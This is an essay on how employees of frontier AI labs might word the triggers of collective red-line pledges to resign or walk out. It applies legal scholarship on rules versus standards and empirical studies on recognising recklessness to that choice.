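# Precise or Open Wording for Red Lines in AI Lab Employee Pledges

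## What is a red-line pledge, and what makes its trigger a rule or a standard?

A red-line pledge is a promise by employees of a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, to act together if the lab does something they have agreed in advance not to accept. They promise to act at some personal sacrifice, usually by stopping work or resigning. Many people who work at these labs think the technology could do enormous harm, and some took the job because their employer promised to be careful. An employee who objects alone can quit, but that does little harm to the lab and ends whatever influence the employee had. A lab would find it harder to ignore a few hundred employees who have all promised to quit over the same thing.

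A pledge works only if people can tell when they have to act on it. It therefore has to describe the unacceptable conduct, either by a plain fact (the lab released a model before outsiders had tested it) or by a quality (the lab released a model recklessly). Legal theorists have argued for decades about the same choice in statutes and contracts, where they call the first kind of wording a rule and the second a standard.

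### The parts of a pledge

Two 2026 proposals on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, together contain nearly every part a pledge can have. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May, proposes that researchers promise to "walk away" from advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs sign the same statement. It leaves both numbers open. Walking away can mean a holiday, unpaid leave, an unauthorised walkout, or coming to the office and working only on safety. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but the names would stay secret until enough people had signed. A website would publish a running count for each lab, without naming the lab, so that signatories could see the threshold approaching and make plans.

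The other proposal came later in the year, in a post that first considers a union. Its author argues that labs attract cautious researchers with safety commitments and then drop the commitments, and that one researcher's threat to quit changes nothing. A union would pool those threats. But on the author's reading of American labour law, a union can bargain over pay, hours and conditions of employment and probably not over business strategy, and it cannot admit supervisors, which may exclude anyone who leads a research team. (Criticism later made the author more hopeful about a union.) The post therefore suggests that employees instead sign a common agreement to resign if the lab crosses certain red lines, and show the agreement to the lab. A third party could keep the signatures confidential and tell the employer only how many there were.

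The author could not say what the red lines should be, though the post describes their phrasing as critical. The lines have to be serious enough that people would give up unvested shares worth millions over them, and an odd result in a laboratory test of a model would not be. But if the lab crosses a line only once disaster is under way, resignations come too late to matter. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are real, yet a hundred slightly different agreements would carry less weight than one. This is one reason to prefer open wording, since people who disagree about particulars can often sign the same vague phrase.

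Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, restates all legal commands as if-then statements and quotes the legal scholar Pierre Schlag's names for the two halves, a "trigger" and a "response". A pledge has the same two parts. The trigger is the condition that obliges signatories to act, and it fires when that condition comes true. It usually describes a red line, which is conduct that signatories will not accept from the lab. The response is the action they promise to take, such as resigning or spending K months away from capability work. A pledge may also have a participation threshold, a minimum number of people who must sign, or act, before anyone has to do anything. The threshold spares each signatory the risk of being the only one to walk out.

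The May proposal has a threshold and an action but no red line, so the headcount alone triggers the action. The resignation agreement has a red line and an action, but its author doesn't word the red line or say how many signatories would make the threat believable.

No pledge of either kind appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Lab employees have organised in other ways. Fortune (2026) reported that in May staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise a union that would represent about 1,000 people. They also demanded the return of an old company commitment against AI for weapons or surveillance in breach of international norms. That demand is a red line of a sort, but a demand need not come with any promise of what staff will do if the company refuses. In July more than 1,200 people signed an open letter from inside the labs which, according to Fortune (2026),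 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. That is also a request for someone else to act. As late as November, Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, raised a strike of two weeks to a month across the labs as "an idea rather than a confident proposal", which suggests that no such scheme was running yet.

### Rules and standards

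A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule. The legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, so a court needs only a radar reading to apply it. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. A court decides afterwards whether driving at 45 in the rain past a school was reasonable, and the driver has to guess what it will decide.

A rule is a trigger whose drafters fix its meaning before the event, so that applying it takes only findings of fact. A standard names a quality, such as recklessness, and leaves its application to judgement after the event. Clermont finds both in the rules of American federal courts. Anyone "who is at least 18 years old and not a party" may deliver court papers, whereas a judge must disallow pre-trial requests for evidence that are "unreasonably cumulative". A birth certificate will settle a dispute about age, but no document will settle whether requests are unreasonably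 cumulative, so the judge has to decide.

For a lab, a rule might read "the lab releases a new model to customers before a named outside evaluator has delivered a written report on it," and the matching standard might read "the lab releases a new model recklessly." Signatories need two dates to apply the rule, but to apply the standard they have to decide how much testing was enough and how much danger a careful lab would have accepted in the same position.

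Legal theorists mostly discuss rules and standards with courts in mind, but the distinction also applies to private promises. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry by a Harvard law professor, notes that parties to a contract face much the same choice between specifying contingencies fairly completely and leaving provisions open-ended. A pledge divides the roles differently from a law, however. With a speed limit, the legislature writes the rule, the driver obeys it and the court judges violations. A pledge's trigger describes the conduct of a lab that has promised the signatories nothing. Unless an outside arbiter steps in, the signatories write the trigger, decide whether it has been met and bear the consequences when it has.

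### Precision, complexity and timing

Much of the confusion about wording comes from treating "precise", "detailed" and "rule-like" as synonyms, which Kaplow does not do. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the article behind the encyclopedia entry, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards only by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. The choice between them then depends largely on cost, since rules cost more to write and less to apply. The entry uses water pollution as an example. A law can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of hazardous substances and let the courts decide, after a release, which substances are hazardous.

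A command's complexity, meaning the number of distinctions it draws, is a separate matter. A list of forbidden substances may have three entries or three thousand, with a different limit for each. Kaplow calls this "precision", which is confusing because in everyday speech a precise term is one that leaves few borderline cases. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is extremely precise in the everyday sense, but it draws about as few distinctions as a law can.

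Triggers can combine these properties in most of the possible ways. The trigger about the evaluator's report is sharp, simple and settled in advance. A ten-page schedule with a separate test for each danger and each class of model would be equally sharp and settled but far more complex. The word "recklessly" is simple and open. Adding "having regard to the testing done, the severity of the possible harm, the strength of the safeguards and the conduct of rival labs" makes it complex but leaves it mostly open. A trigger could also cover anything the lab does that two thirds of the signatories vote to condemn. That trigger would be sharp, since the count is beyond dispute, but it would not be settled in advance, because what it covers would be unknown until the vote.

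So a drafting group that adds factors to make "reckless" more precise gains less than it might expect. The factors give some guidance, and Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, with a partial list or a statement of criteria making a command more rule-like. But someone must still weigh every factor in the long version above.

Kaplow argues that a rule can be subtler than an open standard. A standard lets the judge consider everything, but only a judge with almost unlimited time and money could do so. A tax code, for example, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked how much tax a person ought to pay. Signatories who have a few days to decide whether a release was reckless, with their own jobs at stake, will probably also draw fewer distinctions than a detailed rule would.

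Whether a trigger's meaning is settled in advance depends on what people know as well as on its wording. Kaplow classes a bare ban on hazardous substances as essentially a rule if everyone expects the courts to follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, because a factory can look up the answer before it discharges anything. A pledge against reckless release would become more like a rule in the same way if every signatory and the lab understood that releasing a model against the outside evaluator's advice counted as reckless. Wording that appears factual can also be partly a standard, for example if nobody has settled whether a one-page email is a "written report".

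Clermont is sceptical of the terms "rule" and "standard" because scholars disagree about what the distinction measures and where the line falls, which makes the distinction itself vague. Clermont would define a rule as a checklist of yes-or-no conditions and a standard as a measurement on a scale, but warns drafters that a checklist condition can become a matter of degree in practice. American courts used to grant a temporary restraining order, an emergency command to stop doing something, on what was supposed to be a yes-or-no condition, "irreparable harm". In practice, that condition gave way to the broader test for preliminary injunctions, where courts came to weigh several factors against one another. A trigger such as "The lab deploys a model that poses a catastrophic risk" is also worded as a yes-or-no condition, but deciding whether it has been met takes a judgement of degree.

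Kaplow's test of timing is still the more useful one for a pledge, because a trigger can affect a lab's decision only through what the lab expects beforehand. Signatories also need to work out in advance what would trigger the pledge so they can plan their lives around it.

### Over- and under-inclusion

Authors who fix a trigger's meaning early have to guess what future breaches will look like, and they will guess wrong in two directions. Suppose, under the trigger about the evaluator's report, that engineers discover a flaw a week after a release that lets strangers extract dangerous instructions from the model, and the lab ships a corrected model the same night. The evaluator has not reported on the new model, so the trigger fires, although hardly any signatory would want to resign over a repair. The trigger is over-inclusive because it fires in a case where its authors would not have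 wanted to act.

Now suppose the lab waits for the report. The evaluator concludes that the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the lab releases the model the next morning anyway. The trigger does not fire, because the report exists. Here the trigger is under-inclusive, because it misses just the sort of case that led people to sign.

On paper, the word "recklessly" gives the right result in both cases. Few people would call the repair reckless, and most would call the release against advice reckless. Clermont describes this as a general advantage of standards, which can be fitted to the particular case and so avoid over- and under-inclusion. The advantage depends on people applying the standard well and, in a pledge that needs hundreds of them to act together, on their reaching similar judgments.

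Both failures come from a rule that draws too few distinctions, which is a fault of complexity rather than of the choice to use a rule. The drafters could fix this without making the wording more open, by exempting security repairs and adding a clause about releases against the evaluator's advice. But each repair to the text needs its own definition, such as when a new model is merely a correction of an old one, and nobody can write a clause for a danger that nobody has imagined. Clermont makes the general point that drafters sometimes cannot write a workable rule, because they know too little or because there are too many possible cases.

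### A trigger that only counts heads

The May proposal avoids this difficulty because its trigger doesn't require anyone to judge whether a lab has been reckless, or what counts as a release or a report. A website just checks whether every lab's tally has reached N. The proposal also has no red line for a lab to work around, whereas the resignation agreement predicts that an employer that ignores safety will look for ways around any line it can read.

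The drafters must also decide which labs count. The provisional list in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* has seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The choice matters because the condition requires N signatures at each lab. If N were 100, then 500 signatures at each of six labs and 99 at the seventh would bind nobody. The author wonders whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile, since they may face government scrutiny as well as the risk to their jobs. By contrast, one reader estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI as well.

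The promised action is also open to interpretation. Signatories agree to stop work that advances AI capabilities but may continue safety research, and the two overlap. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can serve either purpose. A researcher who spends the K months on it may believe they have kept the promise, and a colleague may disagree.

The larger drawback is that a headcount is not tied to anything the lab does. A lab cannot avert the stoppage by testing its models more carefully, except indirectly, because happier employees might revoke their pledges. Management therefore has no particular reason to hold back a given release. As a response to misconduct, the trigger is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Everyone who pledged would have to stop work if the tally reached N during a month when the lab had been very careful, but not if the lab did something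 appalling while the tally was one short.

That is fine for someone who objects to the race itself. The proposal's author wants to slow all the labs for a while and draw governments' attention, and thinks that even a tally that never reaches N would be useful as a public count of people willing to take a personal risk. The model was the moratorium on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Synthetic biologists gave up research they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe, and they objected to the research no matter who did it. But a researcher who would gladly work for a careful lab and refuse to work for a careless one cannot express that condition as a number of signatures. The author leaves room for this by asking readers whether the condition should "be of a different shape". One obvious alternative is a pledge that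 takes effect once enough people have signed, but that signatories have to act on only when a red line is crossed. Whoever drafts that version has to put the red line into words.

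## When should a trigger's meaning be settled in advance, and when left open?

A precise trigger takes time to draft whether or not anyone ever needs it, while an open one is quick to write and has to be interpreted only if the lab does something that might count as a breach. Kaplow compares rules and standards largely on this basis. It is a good place to start because anyone drafting a pledge can roughly estimate the work involved.

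### Counting the hours

Kaplow considers the work of drafting a legal command, finding out what it requires, and applying it in court. In the water-pollution example, legislators who list the forbidden substances must first study which ones do harm. If they instead ban "hazardous" releases, they can skip that study, but a factory manager may then need a chemist and a lawyer to predict what a court will decide, and the court must do the study itself if a case comes to trial.

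The legislators pay for their study once, whereas the costs of advice and trials recur each time someone wants to release something. The choice therefore depends a good deal on how often the rule will apply. If ten thousand factories discharge waste every week, one careful study saves ten thousand managers and many judges from guessing. For something that happens once a decade, the study may well be a waste of money.

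A pledge looks more like the once-in-a-decade case. Suppose employees at one lab would need 300 person-hours to agree on a precise trigger, because they have to choose an evaluator, define a "new model" and decide which repairs to exempt. They could adopt the words "reckless deployment" in an afternoon, but judging later whether a deployment was reckless would take 400 hours of gathering evidence and arguing. They estimate a 30% chance of ever needing to make that judgement. If we ignore the afternoon and the few minutes needed to check a precise trigger against the facts, the precise trigger takes 300 hours for certain, and the open one takes 0.3 × 400, or 120 hours, on average. On time alone, the open trigger is better unless the chance of needing it reaches 75%.

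The result depends on what the example leaves out. If employees at three labs adopt the same text, they draft it once but may have to judge it three times, and the expected time for the open version rises to 360 hours. The example also omits the middle stage of Kaplow's comparison, which is finding out what the words require. If 400 people are thinking of signing, and each spends half an hour longer working out what "reckless" might require of them, that adds 200 hours before the lab has done anything. Together with the original 120, that makes 320 hours, so the precise trigger takes slightly less time even at a single lab.

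Time for drafting is also easier to find than time for judging. The drafters can spread their 300 hours over several quiet months, but the 400 hours of judging would fall in the days after a disputed release, when much of the evidence may be confidential and the people weighing it are deciding whether to give up their jobs.

### What the lab can read beforehand

Kaplow's other factor, how closely people comply, matters more for a pledge than any of these sums. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, more of them do, and they follow it more closely than they would follow a standard whose content a court supplies later. A pledge's main purpose is to influence what a lab does before it acts, and it has already failed at that if signatories have to resign.

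In the worked example, an open trigger saves little drafting time compared with the working time a walkout would take. Suppose 300 people sign, and each would lose a month's work in a walkout, about 160 hours. Together they would lose 48,000 hours. The open trigger saves 180 hours, which is less than 0.4% of that. So if precise wording lowers the chance of a walkout by even 0.4 of a percentage point, because managers can see exactly what they must avoid, it saves more time on average than it takes to draft. This comparison leaves out the harm the lab might have done by crossing the line, which people signed the pledge to prevent.

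The weak step is the assumption that a lab will keep away from a line whose meaning is clear, since the lab could instead work right up to it. But the calculation shows that drafters should not choose vague wording merely to save themselves a few weeks of argument.

### Certainty and bias

Lawyers praised rules for their predictability long before economists analyzed their costs. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) traces the usual argument for rules to the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolph von Ihering. His main example was a rule that makes legal capacity depend on age alone.

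According to Kennedy, legal writers since Ihering have agreed that rules of this kind have two great virtues: they provide certainty, and they restrain officials from acting arbitrarily. Certainty lets people adjust their plans in advance and encourages them to make plans at all. Kennedy quotes Montesquieu on Ottoman peasants, who had little reason to improve land that a ruler could take on a whim.

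With a pledge, the employees deciding whether to sign are the people most like those peasants. An engineer with a mortgage might agree to resign if the lab skips an outside test, because the engineer can watch for that and save money if it starts to look likely. The same engineer might refuse to commit to resigning over whatever colleagues later decide is reckless. Open wording may attract people who disagree about particular dangers, but it can deter people who want to know what they are committing to.

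Kennedy uses "arbitrariness" to mean deciding on hidden grounds unrelated to the law's purpose, from bribery to political bias. Under a pledge, the signatories are the officials, and they have plenty of such grounds. Some would lose shares by leaving, and others like or dislike their managers. If the trigger is a reckless release, a signatory who badly wants to stay can find a respectable reason why a release fell just short of reckless, and may sincerely believe it. Such a reason is much harder to find if the trigger is a missing report.

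Kennedy says bluntly that rules produce some wrong results. If the law denies legal capacity to anyone under 21 because immature people lack free will, officials must misjudge immature 25-year-olds and mature 19-year-olds. In Kennedy's view, to adopt a rule is to judge that this kind of arbitrariness does less damage than letting officials decide who has free will. Drafters of a pledge must make a similar judgement between a precise trigger, which could cause a walkout over a harmless repair, and an open one, which could split signatories who have many shares from those who have few.

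Kennedy also warns that lawyers may disagree about whether a word is factual enough to put in a rule, and that the answer can change over time. Some antitrust scholars thought "competition" could settle particular cases, while others thought it was useless without further rules. Drafters might treat "frontier model" as a plain description today and find in two years that people disagree about which models it covers.

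### Three tests of a wording

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, the law professor Diver asks how American agencies should word their regulations. Diver thinks "precision" conflates three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its readers share, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its authors wanted.

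The example is a rule for retiring airline pilots, meant to ground them once the risk of an accident outweighs the expense of training a replacement. The regulator could forbid anyone to fly a commercial airliner after turning 60, forbid anyone to fly who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables combining age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and many other factors. The age limit is clear to everyone, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The wording about unreasonable risk is short and seems to match the aim, but readers will interpret it in very different ways. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they may be too cumbersome for anyone to use.

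A pledge's triggers can be worded in the same three ways. "Releases a model before the evaluator's report" resembles the rule based on a pilot's sixtieth birthday, "releases a model recklessly" resembles the rule against unreasonable risk, and a ten-page schedule of dangers and model classes resembles the tables. Diver doubts that a fourth option could escape the trade-off. If the regulator lets robust sixty-year-olds keep flying, someone has to define "robust", and Diver's candidates are "reasonably healthy" (vague), a test of weightlifting and running (clear but irrelevant), and a return to the tables. The drafters of a pledge would have the same trouble defining "minor" if they exempted minor security repairs.

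Diver also questions the common belief that open wording at least fits its purpose, because vagueness invites misinterpretation. A standard that fits its purpose on paper can turn out both over-inclusive and under-inclusive when people apply it. Drafters who make a text more transparent trade mistakes in applying it for mistakes in specifying it, and may not end up with fewer overall.

Because the look of a text is a poor guide, Diver suggests asking a sample of readers to apply the wording to invented cases. Congruence is measured by the share of answers that match what the drafters intended, transparency by how much the readers agree with one another, and accessibility by how long they take. Diver considers these measures expensive proxies for the real values, but testing a pledge would take little time. Fifty prospective signatories could each spend an hour on twenty imaginary incidents,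 for a total of 50 hours, a sixth of the time the precise trigger took in the worked example. The results might surprise the drafters either way. Diver points out that if pilots all happened to take "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague rule would be as transparent as the sharp one.

Diver expects the best degree of precision to vary from rule to rule, and names several factors that raise or lower it. Three of these factors apply to a pledge, and they conflict.

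Agencies with large, scattered enforcement staffs, such as those for tax and workplace safety, tend to use very transparent rules because nobody can supervise every inspector. Several hundred signatories deciding in different teams are just as scattered, which is a strong argument for a rule that settles the trigger's meaning in advance.

Diver thinks, however, that rational policymakers will favour flexible or intricate formulas where a wrong classification does great harm, and cites the US Supreme Court's dislike of rigid death-penalty statutes. Mass resignation is far less serious than an execution, but a team that resigned by mistake would be hard to bring back once its members had joined other employers, and a dangerous release that nobody resigned over could be worse.

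Disagreement among the drafters is the last pressure towards open wording. The more people take part in drafting and the more their values differ, the harder it is to agree on a rule, so large bodies drift towards phrases like "unreasonable risk". Diver adds that such phrases are most attractive when fewer people will interpret them later. Open wording therefore helps signatories less than it helps a legislature, which can leave a hard question to a small agency. Unless the signatories appoint a committee, they will face the question again themselves, in the same numbers and with the same disagreements, when their jobs depend on the answer.

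### Cases that no drafter foresees

Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) recounts the classic American argument over rules, in which two Supreme Court justices disagreed about drivers at railway crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it was so clear what a careful driver should do that the law could lay down a rule requiring drivers to stop and look. Benjamin Cardozo answered with situations in which stopping to look would be unwise. Holmes could have replied that these were exceptions, and that a rule with a few bad results is still better than the unpredictability of juries. The Lexicon notes that the exchange could have continued much longer.

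A careful drafter could have listed Cardozo's scenarios. Legal philosophers, following H. L. A. Hart, call the harder problem open texture. Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in a circumstance that nobody imagined, or could have imagined, when it was written. Descriptions can fail in the same way, as "All zebras have stripes" would if someone found a zebra without any.

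Suppose a pledge defines its red line as releasing a dangerous model to customers. The lab then develops a model so capable that it keeps the model for itself, and uses it to run the company's own computers with hardly any supervision. This wouldn't trigger the pledge, though most signatories would find it more alarming than a release. A red line defined as recklessness would have covered this case even if nobody had foreseen it, which is a serious advantage in a field that changes quickly. A British government report, *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, finds that people see rules as less suited than broad goals to fast-moving, innovative sectors such as financial services.

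How much trouble an ill-fitting rule causes depends on how its readers treat it. Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning one that people follow even when the result doesn't serve the rule's purpose. A restaurant with a "no dogs" sign can turn away a well-behaved guide dog, or it can consider the reason for the sign and let the dog in. If it always decides by the reason, the sign is only a rule of thumb. People can also take a middle course, deciding each case on its merits but counting the value of having a rule as one of them. A signatory might think it absurd to resign over a repair shipped without a report, but also consider that if everyone ignores the text this time, the lab will conclude that it can safely ignore the text too.

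Narrowing a rule is easier than extending it to cases it doesn't mention. Schauer notes that exempting a guide dog from a sign that bans dogs seems to claim less authority than using the sign to keep out bears and pigs. And when a text lists some things, readers often infer that the omissions were deliberate. Signatories will probably find it easy to excuse a lab when something harmless meets the terms of a precise trigger. They would find it much harder to persuade colleagues to resign over something the text doesn't mention, and the lab would certainly point out that it had done nothing on the list. It is therefore safer for a pledge's triggers to cover too much than too little, provided people are still willing to sign it.

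Drafters have the most reason to settle a trigger's meaning in advance when the conduct is familiar and recurrent, like putting a new model on sale, and the least when they know what kind of harm they fear but not what form it will take.

### When broad wording is the more certain

So far certainty has counted in favour of rules, but the Australian social scientists John and Valerie Braithwaite found that broad standards seemed to give more certainty in nursing-home regulation. In 1987 the Australian government replaced its nursing-home requirements with 31 general standards, such as respecting residents' dignity. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards, which critics dismissed as "motherhood statements". In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit that they agreed with the critics at first and were embarrassed to describe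 the standards to American regulators.

They then tested the standards at about 50 homes. During a government inspection of each home, an experienced nurse rated it on all 31 standards without discussing them with the inspectors. Each rating was "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Nobody expected two people to agree on whether a home had a "homelike environment", but the nurse and the inspectors chose the same rating 88% of the time, and 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterwards.

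American inspectors used far more detailed requirements, over a thousand in most states, and their findings looked very inconsistent. When state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart in a Wisconsin project, they agreed on only 8% of the 437 breaches they recorded. In Tennessee, a second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first team had cited. Agreement was higher, at 58%, in a study that put both teams in the home at the same time.

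The Braithwaites based their explanation on watching inspectors work. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors forgot most of them and reused a familiar few. They formed an overall impression of what was wrong with a home, then looked for a rule to cite. One team found the food so bad that it had no time to document the problems, and marked every dietary rule as met until a dietician could come. The long rulebook increased the inspectors' discretion because they could pick which rules to use. Australian teams, by contrast, could discuss the evidence on every standard. John Braithwaite later generalized the argument in *Rules and Principles* (2002), which holds that principles give more certainty than rules in complex and changing fields.

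The comparison between the countries is weaker than it looks, because the studies measured different things. The Australian figures count every rating, including agreement that a home had met a standard, while the American ones count only breaches. If two teams applied 500 rules and each cited ten breaches, all missed by the other, they would agree on none of the breaches but on 96% of the ratings. The Braithwaites partly answer this worry, since fewer than half the homes were rated "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, and raters were no more likely to agree on good ratings than on bad ones. The Australian result is therefore impressive by itself, but it doesn't show how much worse the Americans were.

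The comparison also gives only limited support for vague wording in a pledge. The American system failed because it had too many rules. A pledge with one or even five precise triggers would not overload anyone's memory, though a ten-page schedule might. The Australian standards were backed by training and regular discussion. About what the standards meant, 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time. Inspectors applied the same 31 standards to home after home and talked through their reasons each time. Even so, the Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistency between states, whose inspectors had trained separately. Signatories at different labs would be similarly separated, and they would have no earlier inspections to learn from.

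When the nurse and the inspectors disagreed, they had collected different information about as often as they had interpreted the standard differently. The standard's drafters could not have prevented the disagreements about facts by choosing better words.

### Agreeing for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) offers a different way to think about signatories who can't agree on what they fear. He observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they look for something more particular that they can all accept.

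Employees who disagree about the risks may find it easier to agree on a precise trigger than a vague one. Suppose one fears biological weapons, another fears losing control of the models, and a third simply wants the company to keep its promises. They might argue for months about what makes a release reckless, but all three could sign a pledge that the lab may not release a model before an outside evaluator has reported on it, without agreeing on the reason.

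People can also agree on abstract wording without agreeing on what it covers, as when they agree to protect freedom of speech but disagree about which speech to protect. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes such agreements from agreements on particular practices and considers them crucial to making constitutions.

Both kinds of agreement attract signatures, but they fail at different times. Employees who signed the trigger about the evaluator's report have already agreed on what will happen if the lab skips the report. Employees who signed "no reckless deployment" may find out only after a deployment that they meant different things by "reckless". Constitution drafters can leave a term like "free speech" open because courts have centuries to decide what it covers, but signatories to a pledge might have only a week to settle what their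 wording means.

### What does not carry over from law

Much of the case for standards depends on having a court. A driver may not know whether a judge will find 45 kilometres an hour reasonable, but the judge will give one answer that binds everyone involved. A pledge normally has no one who can give a binding answer. In the worked example, 400 hours produced a single judgement that everybody accepted. If 300 signatories instead spend ten hours each making up their own minds, they use 3,000 hours. With a 30% chance of having to do this, the expected time is 900 hours, three times that of the precise trigger. The signatories may still disagree afterwards, depending on how much their understanding of a word like "reckless" varies.

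Rules are also weaker without a court. Judges usually apply a speed limit even if they think it's silly, and a higher court can correct those who don't, but nobody can make signatories treat a precise trigger as binding. If the lab skips the report and half the signatories decide that the release was harmless anyway, they have turned their rule back into a standard after spending 300 hours writing it. Perhaps the most that precise wording can do is make such backsliding obvious to colleagues and the lab, but few people like to break a clear promise in front of others.

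Courts also leave precedents. After enough cases, drivers know roughly what "reasonable" speed means on a wet road, and the standard works almost like a rule. A red-line pledge may be triggered only once, after which many of the people who interpreted it no longer work at the lab, so its signatories can't rely on past cases to clarify an open phrase. They could create a substitute for precedent by working through imaginary incidents before they sign, as in Diver's experiment, and publishing the answers on which nearly everyone agreed.

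Courts strike down some vague criminal laws because the state should not punish people who had no way of knowing that they were breaking the law. A lab can hardly make the same objection to a vague pledge, since it has no right to its employees' labour and they may leave for any reason or none. It is the signatories who need fair warning. Unlike a judge or a police officer, they enforce the trigger at their own expense, which gives them a motive to read an open trigger narrowly when the time comes to act, however broadly they meant it when they signed.

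Finally, a pledge is harder to correct than a regulation. In Diver's account, an agency can amend a rule that has gone wrong, though doing so is expensive. Each signatory to a pledge, however, has promised to act on one particular text. If the drafters improve the wording, they have to ask everyone to promise again, and anyone who has grown more attached to the job in the meantime can quietly decline. A mistake in a precise trigger is therefore likely to remain, which is a reason to leave out any technical figure that may soon be obsolete.

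## Would signatories agree that a vague trigger had fired?

Drafters who wanted a definition of recklessness would probably turn to the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that most American states have adopted or drawn on. Under the code, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of causing some harm. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, explain how recklessness differs from the code's other guilty states of mind. A person who acts purposely wants the harm to happen. Someone who acts knowingly has another aim but is practically certain the harm will follow. A reckless person is aware of a smaller risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

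Suppose a lab releases a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. To call the release reckless under this definition, signatories would have to conclude that the managers were aware of the risk, that it was substantial, and that nothing justified taking it.

The code gives no figure for "substantial". Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, quote a Colorado court's example of a person who holds a revolver loaded with one bullet to someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of a death is at most one in six, but the court considered the risk substantial because the harm is so great. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic might be substantial too, but two signatories could agree on those odds and still disagree about whether the risk is substantial.

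Whether a risk is justified is no easier to settle. In the code's official commentary, a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient isn't reckless if the patient has no safer chance. The commentary concedes that no wording can specify how much unjustified risk is too much without being circular, and it leaves that judgement to the jury.

### Can people recognise recklessness?

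Until recently, hardly anyone had tested whether ordinary people can tell these states of mind apart. Shen and colleagues wrote 30 short stories about a man called John, each in five versions. In one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there because he wants to start his carpentry, although he knows there is a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them. In the other versions, he wants the crash, is practically certain of it, is merely careless, or is not at fault at all.

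The researchers gave 201 members of the public the definitions and asked them to read one version of each story and choose the definition that best matched John's state of mind. Subjects correctly classified 88% of the blameless stories and 78% of the purposeful ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones. Guessing would have been correct about 20% of the time. The stories contained the necessary clues, since nine professors of criminal law classified 84% of them correctly.

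To test whether the wording was to blame, Ginther and colleagues ran new experiments with another 1,613 people. They first simplified the definition of recklessness to being "aware of a substantial risk" that one's conduct will cause the result. They dropped the phrase about conscious disregard because a person who acts knowingly also disregards a risk, and a greater one. With the new definitions, subjects recognised 47% of the reckless stories and 63% of the negligent ones, but did worse than before on the blameless ones.

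The researchers then changed the phrases that described John's thoughts. Subjects recognised recklessness 42% of the time when John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur and acts anyway, but 70% of the time when he "realizes there is some risk". Across all the revised phrases, they recognised it 59% of the time. Knowing and reckless conduct were still by far the hardest to classify.

Drafters can't expect to match that improvement. They can rewrite a definition, which raised accuracy by seven percentage points, but most of the remaining gain came from rewriting the stories, and drafters can't control what a lab's managers were thinking. The 59% also overstates the effect of the new wording, because the later experiments used only nine of the stories, which the researchers had picked partly because earlier subjects did better on them.

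However, the most common mistake, calling reckless conduct "knowing", matters less for a pledge than for a criminal trial. In Colorado, a knowing killing carries 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one may end in probation. But a signatory who thinks the lab knowingly caused harm will almost certainly agree that a trigger about recklessness has fired. In the experiment with the 59% success rate, about 70% of the wrong answers to reckless stories were "knowing". If those count as correct, about 88% of responses put John's conduct at reckless or worse, which is much more encouraging for anyone drafting an open trigger.

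Confusing recklessness with carelessness is more serious, because the difference determines whether the trigger fires at all. Subjects also struggled to tell these two apart, even with the revised definitions. After an honest blunder by the lab, some signatories may therefore believe they have to resign while others see an ordinary mistake.

Replacing "recklessly" with a stronger word such as "intentionally" would not remove the disagreement. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Mueller, Solan and Darley asked people about an employer whose worker is electrocuted during an emergency repair. The study varied how likely the employer had thought an injury was, from 3% to 100%. Even at 3%, 35% of subjects who read the reckless version said the employer had acted intentionally. Signatories who agreed on every fact, including the odds, might still split, with about a third saying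 the trigger had fired and the rest saying it had not.

Earlier studies reached different results. Severance, Goodman and Loftus found in 1992 that intention and negligence were the only two mental states students could reliably tell apart, and that giving them legal definitions made no difference. Robinson and Darley, in the early 1990s, found that people did assign more blame to knowing acts than to reckless ones. Shen and colleagues note that subjects in both studies saw every version of a story together, which makes the differences obvious. After a real release, signatories would have only one version to judge.

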